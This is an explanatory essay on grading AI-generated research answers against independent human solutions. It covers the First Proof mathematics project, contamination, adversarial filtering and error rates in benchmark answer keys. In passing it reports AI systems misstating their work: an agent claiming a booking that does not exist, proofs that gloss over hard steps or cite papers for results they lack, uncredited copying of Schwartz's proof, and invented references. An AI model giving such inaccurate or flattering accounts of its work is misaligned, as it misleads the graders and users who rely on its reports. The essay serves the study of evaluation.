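# Grading AI Research Answers Against Independent Human Solutions

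## What a grader sees and what a human solution adds

AI systems now answer research questions with proofs of new theorems, literature surveys, experiment plans and working code. These answers are harder to grade than exam answers because the grader often doesn't know the correct answer beforehand. One way around this is to ask the AI system a question that a human expert has already answered in private. When graders use the expert's answer, it is called a *reference solution*. It is *independent* if the expert reached it without the tested system's help, the system had no access to it, and nobody revised it after reading the system's answer. The best-documented project of this kind is First Proof, in which mathematicians pose questions from their unpublished work. For the first round, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026, *First Proof*) posted ten questions and kept their own answers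 encrypted for a short time.

A hypothetical case shows why a grader might want an independent human solution. A mathematician asks an AI system whether every network of a certain kind splits into two equal halves with only a few links between them. The system answers yes and gives a nine-page proof with four lemmas and clean notation. Nearly all of the proof depends on the third lemma, which the system justifies with "standard arguments" and a citation to an old paper. The grader works in the field but has spent two evenings on the question without solving it, and nothing in the proof looks wrong. A colleague settled the question last year and has an unpublished six-page proof.

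Real graders have had similar problems. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the First Proof organizers found some of the February 2026 answers nearly impossible to vet, and sometimes could not tell how much of the work the AI had done without coaxing from mathematicians. Graders have also seen flaws like the weak third lemma. A *referee* is a human expert in the question's field who reads and grades an answer. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that referees in the project's second round complained repeatedly that AI systems wrote out the routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hard ones, or cited papers for results that those papers do not contain.

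### What is on the desk and what is missing

The grader has the question, the answer, the published literature and sometimes a reference solution. The grader does not have the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal states while it worked, its reasoning logs, its training data or any discarded attempts. *Output-only evaluation* means judging an answer from its text alone. *Process evidence* is evidence of how the answer was produced, such as logs, prompts, the number of attempts and any human help.

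Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, makes a similar distinction between the "transcript", which is the complete record of a run, and the "outcome", which is the state of things when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The guide also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its surrounding software together. A *harness* is software that calls one or more models many times to produce or check a research answer. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so a good grade applies to the model and harness together.

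A grader who sees only a successful answer cannot tell how many failed attempts were discarded. Suppose a system solves a given problem in one run out of ten. Over twenty independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If someone submits only a successful run, the grader reads the same text that a system with a perfect record would have produced. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, criticize announcements of AI mathematics for this omission, describing them as "a numerator without a denominator." Drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, they add that announcements often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance and the degree of *contamination*, which is the presence of a question or its solution in material that the system has learned from or can look up.

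### Judging the output and judging the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith generalizes the distinction to any case where someone wants to know whether the output of a process has some property. His example is checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate. An output-focused evaluator reads the book and tries to follow the physics, while a process-focused evaluator asks which professors wrote it and how the peer review went.

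Most real evaluations mix the two, often without the evaluator noticing. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. This judgment of the output also depends on a belief about the process, namely that Bob could not invent such a detailed story. The detail is evidence of Bob's innocence only to the extent that P(detailed story | innocent) exceeds P(detailed story | guilty). If Bob were a superintelligence, a false story would be as detailed as a true one, so the two probabilities would be equal and the detail would provide no evidence of his innocence.

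Nine tidy pages of mathematics from a human author likewise suggest weeks of care, and a referee who trusts that care reads the third lemma more charitably. A language model can produce tidy pages whether or not the argument holds. Carlsmith makes a related point about software. An employer's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee hid on purpose, and it is still good enough if the employer has separate reasons to think the employee isn't hiding any. Such reasons are harder to find with AI systems, so graders have to rely more on reading the output.

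In First Proof's second round, the referees read solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and did not know which system had written which. The organizers could vouch for how the solutions were produced because they ran every system themselves, with no human interaction after the start.

### Four uses of a human solution

The proof in the colleague's drawer is useful in several ways, and a grade means different things depending on how the grader used it.

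The simplest way to use a human solution is as an *answer key*, checking whether the AI system reached the same conclusion as the expert. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which a harness named Ansatz worked on the ten problems of First Proof's third round, and a second language model, acting as a *model grader*, compared its results with the published human answers. The paper correctly labels the resulting grades "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews." One problem in the second round ended by asking whether a certain space is contractible (can be shrunk continuously to a point), and a random guess would answer that correctly half the time. Agreement with the key is weak evidence that the argument works, though disagreement is a strong sign of an error in one of the two solutions.

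A human solution can also be the source of a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for scoring an answer. *PACE* (2026) presents a system for proving theorems and a benchmark of 51 results from 24 papers. Evaluators get the reference proofs, a list of what a proof has to establish, and scoring notes, while the tested systems get none of this as they write. The source papers are published, however, so a proof may have been in a system's training data. In software, the rubric can be a program. For *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had an agent built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to resolve real issues in open-source projects, then ran the agent's code against the tests that human developers had written for their own solutions.

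Criteria that come from one solution can include that solution's arbitrary choices. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a task that never says where to save a file, with a test that checks only one location. A correct program that saves the file elsewhere fails.

A human solution also "proves that the task is solvable," as Anthropic says of working reference solutions, and without that proof a failure is hard to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a set of open mathematical problems whose makers estimate that 10 to 40 percent of the tasks have no solution of the required form. On their own benchmark of 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, the best of five AI models solved 3 percent, and nobody knows how long a human would need for the rest.

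People who have solved a problem can say how hard it was, and the contributors to First Proof's second round recorded this before the test. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński needed several days for their problem, though a referee thought an expert who knew certain papers well could solve it in a few hours. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time for about two weeks on a problem in metric geometry. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti took four to five weeks over a question about a randomly disturbed heat equation. One of the four AI systems solved the heat equation problem, and none made substantial progress on Guth's. These are only two cases, but they are a reason to be wary of using human hours to measure how hard a problem is for an AI system.

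Finally, graders can compare the two solutions and judge which is better. The human solution then serves as a *human baseline*, which is human performance on the same task, used as a comparison for an AI system's performance. The correct AI solution to the heat equation problem took a different route from the human one, and the route impressed the referees. An answer key would not have shown them this difference, because both proofs reach the same conclusion.

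### Kinds of research answer

How far a reference solution can settle a grade depends on what sort of answer the question calls for.

If the answer is a *value* (a number, a formula, a yes or no), there is one right answer, though it may have several equivalent forms. For example, mathematicians know that the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a color is 5, 6 or 7, but they don't know which. Once someone finds out, they can grade anyone else's answer in a second.

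A statement may have many correct proofs, so a referee should not mark an argument down for differing from the reference proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts proof problems with short-answer mathematics for this reason, noting that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

An answer can be correct on one reading of a problem and still miss the intended one. Google's research agent Aletheia offered solutions to 212 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and mathematicians could reach a verdict on 200 of them. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that 137 were wrong, 63 were technically correct on some reading of the problem, and only 13 were correct on the intended reading. An independent human solution helps modestly here by showing which question its author had in mind.

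A *literature report* has no single right answer. A grader can check whether each claim in it is right by comparing it with the sources, but Anthropic's guide warns that experts may disagree about whether the whole report is comprehensive, and that the ground truth shifts as the underlying sources change. The guide's general test of a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. The *agreement rate* measures this as the share of cases in which two graders reach the same verdict.

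A *proposal*, such as a research plan or an argument for a way of making AI systems safe, is even harder to grade, because several good ones may exist and the grader may have no experiment or formal check to rely on. Carlsmith calls this kind of work "conceptual research" and observes that people evaluate it by "just thinking about it," with a worse track record than in the sciences. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe "fuzzy tasks," which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If they are right, an expert's own proposal is a doubtful answer key, because the same flaw may affect both the proposal and the grading.

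A *tested method* is a method with results, such as a training technique that lowers an error rate or a program that runs faster. Many methods can work, so again there is no single right answer, but the results often include a number, and two methods scored on the same test are easy to rank. Carlsmith calls the clearest cases "number go up." Most empirical research also raises questions that can't be settled by the number alone, such as whether the experiment was sensible and how to interpret the results. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about those questions, because more data can usually correct a bad judgment.

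### Correctness, novelty, exposition and attribution

A correct answer can still be poorly written or fail to credit earlier work. First Proof (2026) distinguishes *correctness* (whether the solution is right), *exposition* (whether the writing is clear) and *attribution* (whether the solution credits the existing work it relies on). First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that referees in the project's third round scored each quality separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly, but the referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. The most accurate system, a harness named ProofCouncil, got nine right, yet a third of its answers had negative average scores for exposition.

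The second-round referees also had to assess *novelty*, whether the answer contains new ideas, which is the most awkward of the four. A grader can establish correctness by working through the text, but judging novelty requires knowing what everyone else has written. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) went through Erdős problems marked as open and could address 13 of them. Solutions to 8 of these already existed in the literature, and the other 5 seemed new.

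A literature search can show little more than that a result seems new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum participant with a record of finding forgotten solutions looked for an earlier answer to a problem that an AI system had solved. The participant found none, but the paper acknowledges that one might exist. Software cannot yet settle the question either. Proof assistants, which check proofs line by line, can certify that theorems follow from their assumptions, but not that they are new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) considers counting a theorem as new if the main library of machine-checked mathematics lacks it. It finds that this rule fails because it would also count trivial theorems that nobody had bothered to record and results that mathematicians published long ago in ordinary prose.

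One problem from First Proof's second round involved all four qualities. Richard Schwartz had recently proved an old conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and he gave the AI systems a variant that they could not settle by quoting the published theorem. He wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike the human one would be wildly impressive. Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's earlier proof into the new setting. Several of the solutions followed the earlier paper line by line without citing it, and even used its own terminology and the same letters as labels. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human who submitted such a solution would have faced a charge of plagiarism. Under the rules of the round, bad citations could not lower the grade of a comprehensible and correct proof below "minor revisions", which counted as a pass.

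## How an independent human solution is produced

First Proof collected ten problems between March and May 2026, including Schwartz's Möbius band problem, and gave them to four AI systems at the end of May. Most of the preparation went into making sure that the human solutions were right and that no AI system could have seen them.

### Finding a solved problem that nobody has published

First Proof needs questions that have been solved but not published, and these are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few a year. For the first round they mostly used lemmas, the small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger result. Mathematicians seldom publish lemmas as separate papers, as Scientific American explained, so a lemma can remain unpublished for a long time. Abouzaid and colleagues still put considerable effort into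 picking the right lemma from a longer work.

The proof also has to be short. The limit was about five pages in the first round, because of the technical limitations of the AI systems then available, and eight in the second. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) raised it to twelve. A page limit excludes results that have no short proof. It also reveals the proof's approximate length, which a mathematician working on an open problem would not know. Anyone who had read the project's paper knew that the first-round proofs took roughly five pages. The prompts in that round's trial runs also stated that the question had an answer, which a mathematician working on an open problem would not know either.

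Contributors to the second round had to write a complete proof with accurate references. They also agreed not to do paid work for AI companies from March to September 2026, and not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not keep the text of the exchange.

Contributors estimate each problem's difficulty in their *pre-registered statements*, which also describe the argument's novelty and the proof strategy. Recording the estimate in advance prevents people from calling a problem easy only after an AI system has solved it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy reported four to five months of serious effort, in bursts between 2020 and 2023. Sucharit Sarkar, who had asked whether a certain space is contractible, described a few hours of work with two coauthors. They spent two or three of those hours trying to prove a property that the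 space turned out not to have, then immediately found a counterexample. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang estimated that an advanced AI system had a 60 to 70 percent chance of finding the right answer and the right construction for their problem, and a 40 to 50 percent chance of verifying the construction correctly.

### Trial runs on current models

Before the first round, the organizers spent a few weeks trying about 20 questions on Google's and OpenAI's best public models. They wanted to know whether a model could understand a question from a one-page statement, and whether it would find an existing answer that the question's author had missed.

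A trial run can cause a leak, because the question goes to an AI company's servers. The organizers switched off the setting that lets the companies train on users' conversations, but they understood the terms to mean that Google still kept the text for 3 days and OpenAI for 30 days, with longer periods in some cases. The trial prompts contained the questions but not the proofs, so the worst realistic outcome was that someone at a company got an early start on solving them.

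For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues had the authors query models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under zero data retention, with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt. This improved secrecy but weakened the trial. Nobody tried the problems on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which three of the four systems in the real test relied on, because it was not available on those terms. Gilbert, who contributed to the second round, adds in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the models in the trials could not search the web and sometimes invented references. The systems in the real test could fetch papers and had 24 hours.

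Gilbert also describes contributors rewording their questions to get the best results from the models. One of them found that the models could solve his problem once it was suitably phrased. A model's failure in a trial may therefore be partly due to how the question was worded.

### Refereeing, encryption and release

In the second round, each human solution had one expert referee, who checked it for clarity and correctness, and some authors revised their solutions in response. The organizers then chose the final ten problems to balance fields, regions and perceived difficulty. The AI systems' answers later got two or three referees each, more than the human solutions they were compared with.

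In the first round, the questions were public for about a week before the answers were, so outsiders needed some assurance that the answers already existed. On February 5, 2026, the authors encrypted their solutions, making them unreadable without a key, and posted the encrypted files. They released the solutions on February 13.

Encrypting the proof hides it from AI systems that search the web and prevents later changes to it. With an ordinary cipher, nobody can in practice find a second key that turns the same file into a different sensible proof, so an author who reads an AI answer after the file is posted cannot add its idea to the solution. In the trial runs, an AI system's answer to Tamara Kolda's question needed less computation than Kolda's own method and contained an insight that Kolda had not had. Kolda's solution appeared without these improvements. But encryption can't rule out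 changes made before the file is posted, and the last trial runs took place on February 4 and 5.

Other projects have used the same method. For a challenge in July 2026, the Ramanujan Machine (2026), which looks for formulas for mathematical constants, posted some formulas whose proofs it kept encrypted and others that nobody had proved.

In the second and third rounds, First Proof ran the AI systems itself, so it could publish the problems and solutions together afterwards. In the third round, it tested the systems from October 2 to 5 and released everything on October 14. Readers have to trust the organizers about the dates because there is no file to check, as there was in February.

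Once a solution is released, graders can no longer assume that a system hasn't seen it. The team behind the harness Ansatz tried the third-round problems after the solutions were out. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, the team ran the harness offline and removed the pre-registered statements, which give away the intended answers, from the problem pages. These steps prevent a system from looking up the solution, but they don't help if the model was trained on it, as models trained after October 14 may well have been.

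### Three kinds of independence

These precautions protect three different things, and a solution can keep one while losing another.

*Independence from the training data* means freedom from contamination. A solution loses this independence when it is published, and can also lose it through a talk, a note on a personal web page, a chat log that a company keeps, or an agreement between a test-maker and an AI company. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a well-known set of unpublished mathematics problems, and has access to some of the problems and solutions.

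*Independence from the tested system* means that the expert reached and wrote the solution without that system's help. This matters because two solvers who share a source also share its mistakes. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the expert is wrong 5 percent of the time and the AI system 30 percent. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on the wrong answer in 1.5 percent of cases (0.05 × 0.30), compared with 30 percent if the expert takes the answers from the system.

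Zero data retention stops the company from learning about the problem, but it doesn't keep the human solution independent of the model's output, which the author still reads. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer mention in their pre-registered statement that Opus, Gemini and ChatGPT have information about the one solved case of their problem, which suggests that they wrote the statement after trying the models. Nothing indicates that they took any mathematics from the models. To remove the doubt, a stricter protocol would have authors hand in their solutions before the first trial run.

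*Independence from the grader* means that the person who judges the AI system's answer did not write the reference solution and has no stake in it. The first round's trial runs had no such independence, since each author commented on the AI answers to their own question. The second round came much closer, but authors still suggested the referees for their own problems and gave quick opinions on the submissions. The editors used those opinions to decide whether an answer needed two referees or three.

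Schwartz seems to have been both author and referee for the Möbius band problem. One answer cited older papers but not Schwartz's, and a reviewer wrote that it was "pretty shocking that mine is not." Abouzaid and colleagues say only that the reviewer's identity can be deduced.

Letting an author suggest referees seems fairly harmless. In a narrow field the author often knows who is competent, and journals ask authors for names for the same reason. The risk is that the author names close colleagues who favor the same methods and find an unfamiliar route less convincing. The quick opinions affected how many people read an answer, not what grade they gave it. Having an author referee is more worrying, because the author may measure every answer against the one proof he or she already believes, though the author is also unusually well placed to notice a gap. In Schwartz's case, the obvious temptation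 was to punish an AI system for using his work without credit. The answer still passed with minor revisions, the referees did not know which system had written it, and at least one other referee read it. The breach therefore probably did little damage there, though First Proof could have avoided it by asking Schwartz for a comment and having someone else grade the answer.

### What "unpublished" leaves open

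The second round lost two candidate problems during the trial runs. A model's response immediately reduced one problem to a result in the literature. For the other, a model's search found a reference from which the result followed quickly, and the author asked to withdraw the problem. Both problems met the project's definition of "unpublished" because their authors had solved them and had not published the solutions.

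The definition covers only the author's proof. Nobody had posted the proofs, but other people had published theorems that made them nearly unnecessary. An expert can easily miss such a theorem, especially if it comes from a neighboring field and uses different vocabulary. A language model trained on both literatures is much less likely to miss it. The problems that stayed in First Proof were therefore contaminated to varying degrees.

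The clearest case is Martin Hairer's question in the first round, which asks whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory keeps the same null sets when it is shifted. A short sketch of the proof had been on Hairer's homepage for some time, although the paper that introduced the round said the answers had never appeared on the internet. In a trial run, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.

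Joe Kileel's question had no such sketch, but like Schwartz's, it was a variant of the author's own published work. It was a fourth-order version of a theorem that Kileel and two coauthors had published in 2024. Kileel commented that a model would have a head start if it found and understood the paper. Kolda learned of a connection to published work only after the AI system had answered, by searching for the key idea and finding it in a 2016 paper.

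A private proof thus rules out the possibility that the system copied the author's solution, but it doesn't show that the system came up with the main idea. To check that, someone has to search the literature again after seeing the system's answer, as Kolda did, because the answer may draw on papers that the human author never needed.

The two withdrawals also show that the trial runs partly worked, since they caught problems that the authors could not have caught alone. But a 30-minute attempt without web search will miss some of what a 24-hour run with access to papers can find, so there are probably more than two.

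### Dropping the questions that models can solve

*Adversarial filtering* means discarding or rewriting questions that current models already answer correctly. Test-makers do this to avoid wasting graders' time. Thirty experts came to Harvard for two days to grade the second round, and they would have learned little from grading answers to questions that any model can handle.

The practice can bias scores, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *FrontierScience*, which presents OpenAI's benchmark of expert-written questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The question writers discarded or changed draft questions that one of OpenAI's internal models did well on, so Wang and colleagues expect the scores to be biased against OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 still came first, with 77 percent on the short-answer questions against 76 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and its lead might have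 been wider without the filtering.

To illustrate the distortion, suppose a test-maker tries 100 questions on model A, drops the 50 it solves, and keeps the rest. Model B, from another company, also solves 50 of the original 100, including 40 that A solved and 10 that A did not. Model C, A's successor, solves 45 of the questions that A solved and 10 that A did not.

| Model | All 100 questions | The 50 questions that A failed |
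|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| C | 55% | 20% |

On the filtered test, B looks far better than A, though the two are equal. C appears to be 20 points better than A but is really only 5 points better, and the test omits the 5 questions that A could solve and C cannot. C also looks no better than B, though it is better.

Chance makes this worse. Suppose A always solves 40 of the 100 questions and solves another 20 about half the time, again averaging 50. In the trial it fails about 10 of those 20, and these stay in the test with the 40 it never solves. When the test-maker runs A again, it solves about 5 of the 10, and its score rises from 0 to 10 percent although the model has not changed.

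First Proof's second round has the same difficulty. The models in the April trials solved none of the ten problems, and in the real test at least one AI system got a passing grade on seven of them. The zero was partly a result of selection, because the organizers had used the trials to screen out problems that a model could solve by a standard approach. The systems in the real test also had stronger models, more time and better access to papers. The published results don't show how much each of these factors contributed, so the rise from zero to seven shouldn't be read as a month's progress.

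A problem can also be filtered out because models are expected to solve it. Gilbert's problem combined probability and graph theory, and the trial models struggled with one step. In the following months, OpenAI announced so many results in combinatorics that Gilbert expected models to solve this step too, and the problem ended up in a smaller set for public experiments. The first round was less selective and kept Kileel's and Kolda's questions, even though models gave essentially correct answers to both in the February trials.

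Filtering makes a test hard for the models available at the time. Adamczewski and Bloom object that First Proof's problems are few and may no longer challenge current systems. By October, at least one system had solved each of the ten problems in the third round. Test-makers could reduce the distortion by filtering with a model they do not plan to test. Better still, they could keep the discarded questions and report scores on the whole pool, which in the example would give the correct 50, 50 and 55 percent.

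### What a reference solution costs

FrontierScience and ExpertMath, a mathematics collection, obtained their human solutions in other ways. Comparing their methods with First Proof's helps explain why First Proof has so few human solutions.

For the research half of FrontierScience, 45 scientists wrote tasks that should take at least three to five hours, each with a solution that would earn full marks. At least two other experts reviewed each task, and another group then checked the whole set. If the writer and reviewer could not resolve a disagreement, they discarded the question. This is more review than a First Proof solution gets, but the novelty requirement is looser because a task could be inspired by published work as long as the task itself was new.

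Wang and colleagues started with more than 200 research tasks and published 60. They keep the others private to detect contamination. If models improve much faster on the public tasks than on the private ones, the public solutions have probably entered the training data. A constant gap between the two sets would be weak evidence of contamination, because the public tasks were hand-picked. First Proof publishes everything, so it has to find ten new problems for each round.

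Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, paid ExpertMath contributors about $600 per package, each containing a research-level problem, up to two variants, and solutions to all of them. The 70 packages included 122 variants, so the total was roughly $42,000 for 192 solved problems, or about $220 each. The solutions range from expositions of several pages to brief sketches and pointers to other papers, and every problem has a short final answer that software can check. A sketch is enough for checking a final answer, but it is less useful to a referee checking whether a particular step of a proof is sound. Son and colleagues did not restrict the collection to problems that current models fail to solve, and at least one of the models they tested could solve 32 of the original 70.

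The variants give some protection against memorized answers. One ExpertMath problem asks for a number attached to a symmetry group called D₈, and the answer is 11,504. Its variant asks for the corresponding number for the group E₇, so a system that has only seen the first answer still has to work out the second. The variants are designed to be straightforward for anyone who understands the original problem. Son and colleagues also use this property to grade answers without a reference solution.

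At $600, a package costs about one day's pay for a professor who earns $150,000 a year. That wouldn't cover weeks of new research, so the authors presumably drew on things they already knew. At the same salary, the four to five weeks that went into First Proof's heat equation problem would cost $12,000 to $15,000 for one person, and three people worked on it. First Proof pays for workshops, refereeing and testing, and not for the research, which the mathematicians were going to do anyway. This keeps costs low but limits the supply to what mathematicians happen to have finished and not yet published.

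Gilbert reports that the contributors debated whether they should be paid. Mathematicians tend to see problems as belonging to the community and to work on them for no more than travel and food, while a business would expect to pay for data this valuable. The money would probably have to come from sources close to the AI companies. First Proof already accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests. In the second round, it spent such donations on creating problems and assessing solutions. It does not use them to pay its editors or directors.

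## When the human solution is wrong or incomplete

A fully independent human solution can still be wrong. First Proof has a referee check each solution before use, but many larger collections of expert-written questions get a lighter check, and auditors have found errors in a large share of them. A grader using a wrong solution will mark correct answers as mistakes and may give credit to a system that repeats the expert's error.

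### How reference errors change a score

Let p be the share of questions that a system truly answers correctly, e the share of references that are wrong, and m the chance that the system's answer matches a wrong reference. If the system is no better or worse on the questions with wrong references than on the rest, then

measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + em.

Measured accuracy is p(1 − e) + em, where p(1 − e) is the share of all answers that are correct and graded against correct references, and em is the share that are wrong but match wrong references. If 90% of the AI's answers are correct, 10% of the references are wrong, and no wrong answer matches a wrong reference (p = 0.9, e = 0.1, m = 0), measured accuracy is 0.81.

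If a fraction e of the reference solutions is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 1 − e, because a correct answer can't match a wrong reference. With one wrong reference in ten, it scores 90 percent. A system can score higher only by repeating the experts' mistakes, so a higher score suggests that it has seen the answer key.

The measured score is lower than the true score by e(p − m). When m is 0, the difference is ep, which grows as the system improves. The table shows this for 1,000 questions with e = 0.1 and m = 0.

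| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 820 | 20 |
| 50% | 45% | 550 | 50 |
| 90% | 81% | 190 | 90 |
| 99% | 89.1% | 109 | 99 |

Nearly all of the weakest system's failures are real mistakes, while nine out of ten of the strongest system's failures come from errors in the key. These errors also make progress harder to see. When a system's accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 90 to 99 percent, its real mistakes fall from 100 to 10, but the answers marked wrong fall only from 190 to 109.

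If m is 0 for every system, reference errors shrink the gaps between systems but don't change their order. The order can change if one system matches more of the wrong references than another, or if the errors are concentrated in a subject where one system is strong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions an audit of a database-query benchmark in which correcting the questions and references could change the ranking of methods.

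### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), made by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, is a set of 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes a $500,000 prize pool and a rule that a question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed it.

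Adversarial filtering of this kind tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly appears to have failed. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have wrong keys and 95 are sound, and models can correctly answer 80 percent of the questions in each group. The filter removes 76 of the sound questions and, if the models never match a wrong key, none of the faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5 percent to 21 percent (5 of 24). The models score zero on the remaining 24 questions, although they answer 4 of them correctly. HLE's filter was about this severe, since more than 70,000 attempts produced roughly 13,000 questions that the models failed.

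In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its agent Crow and independent experts to audit HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted around 30 percent of the official answers and supported around 50 percent, while the other 20 percent depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have only ever made a few atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of terrestrial gases leave it out.

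The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. HLE's organizers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 percent when the review counted every question to which at least one expert objected, so part of the gap between the two audits comes from how they counted. Published papers can also be wrong, so an answer key that contradicts one isn't necessarily wrong.

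The problem extends beyond chemistry and biology to physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 multi-step HLE physics questions. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and an in-house expert settled the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain. Many of the revisions fixed notation or a faulty explanation rather than a wrong answer. Among the defects in the answers themselves, about 70 percent in chemistry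 and 97 percent in biology and medicine were plainly wrong answers.

The corrections raised the scores of seven models by about 8 to 12 percentage points on the text-only questions. On the questions whose problem or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14 to 52 percent and from third place to first, although the seven models kept their order on the full set. Some of the increase in scores may come from how Zhai and colleagues looked for errors. Auditors are more likely to notice a wrong reference when the models contradict it than when they happen to match it, so this kind of audit finds more of the errors that lower scores than of those that raise them.

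### The correction of FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians write and review the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI once had a random sample reviewed again and estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected version in June and reported errors in 42 percent of the problems.

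The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, so errors affected 147 of the original 350. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the highest possible score would have been 58 percent, and a system with a true accuracy of 87 percent would have scored about 50 percent. On the corrected problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the main set and 88 percent on the hardest tier. All the models scored higher after the corrections, and their ranking stayed similar.

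The second human review had thus underestimated the error rate by a factor of about eight. One possible reason is that a reviewer who reads the author's solution is more likely to make the same mistake than someone who solves the problem independently. If so, a second independent solution is a better check on a reference solution than a second person's review.

### When the human list leaves things out

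The human reference for a literature report can be incomplete even if every entry in it is right. Test-makers often use a published paper's bibliography as the answer key and ask an AI system to find the papers in it. They measure *recall*, the share of the listed papers that the system finds, and *precision*, the share of the system's papers that are on the list. The system loses precision when it finds a relevant paper that the bibliography omits, and it loses recall when it misses one that the bibliography includes for an unpredictable reason.

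Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, tested the citation lists of 250 computer science papers from June 2025. A model grader scored the relevance of each cited paper from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. Of the 9,204 human citations, 51.4 percent scored at least 60, the threshold for moderate relevance. Sahu and colleagues also took equally long lists from the top of several AI rankings. For the two strongest rankings, 86.0 and 87.8 percent of the listed papers met the same threshold.

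Half of the human citations may have looked poor because the grader read the full text of the citing paper but only the title and abstract of each cited one. Researchers often cite a paper because they used its software or training algorithm, and an abstract rarely reveals this. The AI rankings were based on the same texts that the grader compared, so they selected for nearly the same thing it rewarded. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single model grader and had not checked it against human ratings.

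The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. The grader gave 38.2 percent of the human citations a score of exactly 40, one step below moderately relevant. If 40 were a passing score, about 90 percent of the human citations would pass, compared with at least 96 percent for the two strongest AI rankings. The gap would shrink from about 35 points to less than 10.

Favoritism explains little of it. The human lists were 2.5 times as likely as the best AI rankings to cite the author or a direct collaborator, but such citations made up only 5.1 percent of the human lists. They also scored slightly higher on average than the other human citations, so removing them would lower the lists' average score.

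The 51 percent figure is therefore weak evidence against the papers the authors cited, but there is better evidence that their lists are incomplete. Only 17 percent of the top 20 papers in the most precise AI ranking appeared in the human bibliography, yet the grader considered most of that ranking's papers relevant. Even if the grader was too generous, a score based on the human list probably counts many useful papers as errors.

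Experts can correct for this by judging the extra papers. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), human experts and three AI tools each gathered references. The experts then marked the irrelevant AI references and counted the relevant ones they had missed. This gives the AI tools credit for finding something new. However, it takes more expert time, and the experts have to judge papers that, if relevant, would show that their own search was incomplete.

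### Revising the reference before scoring

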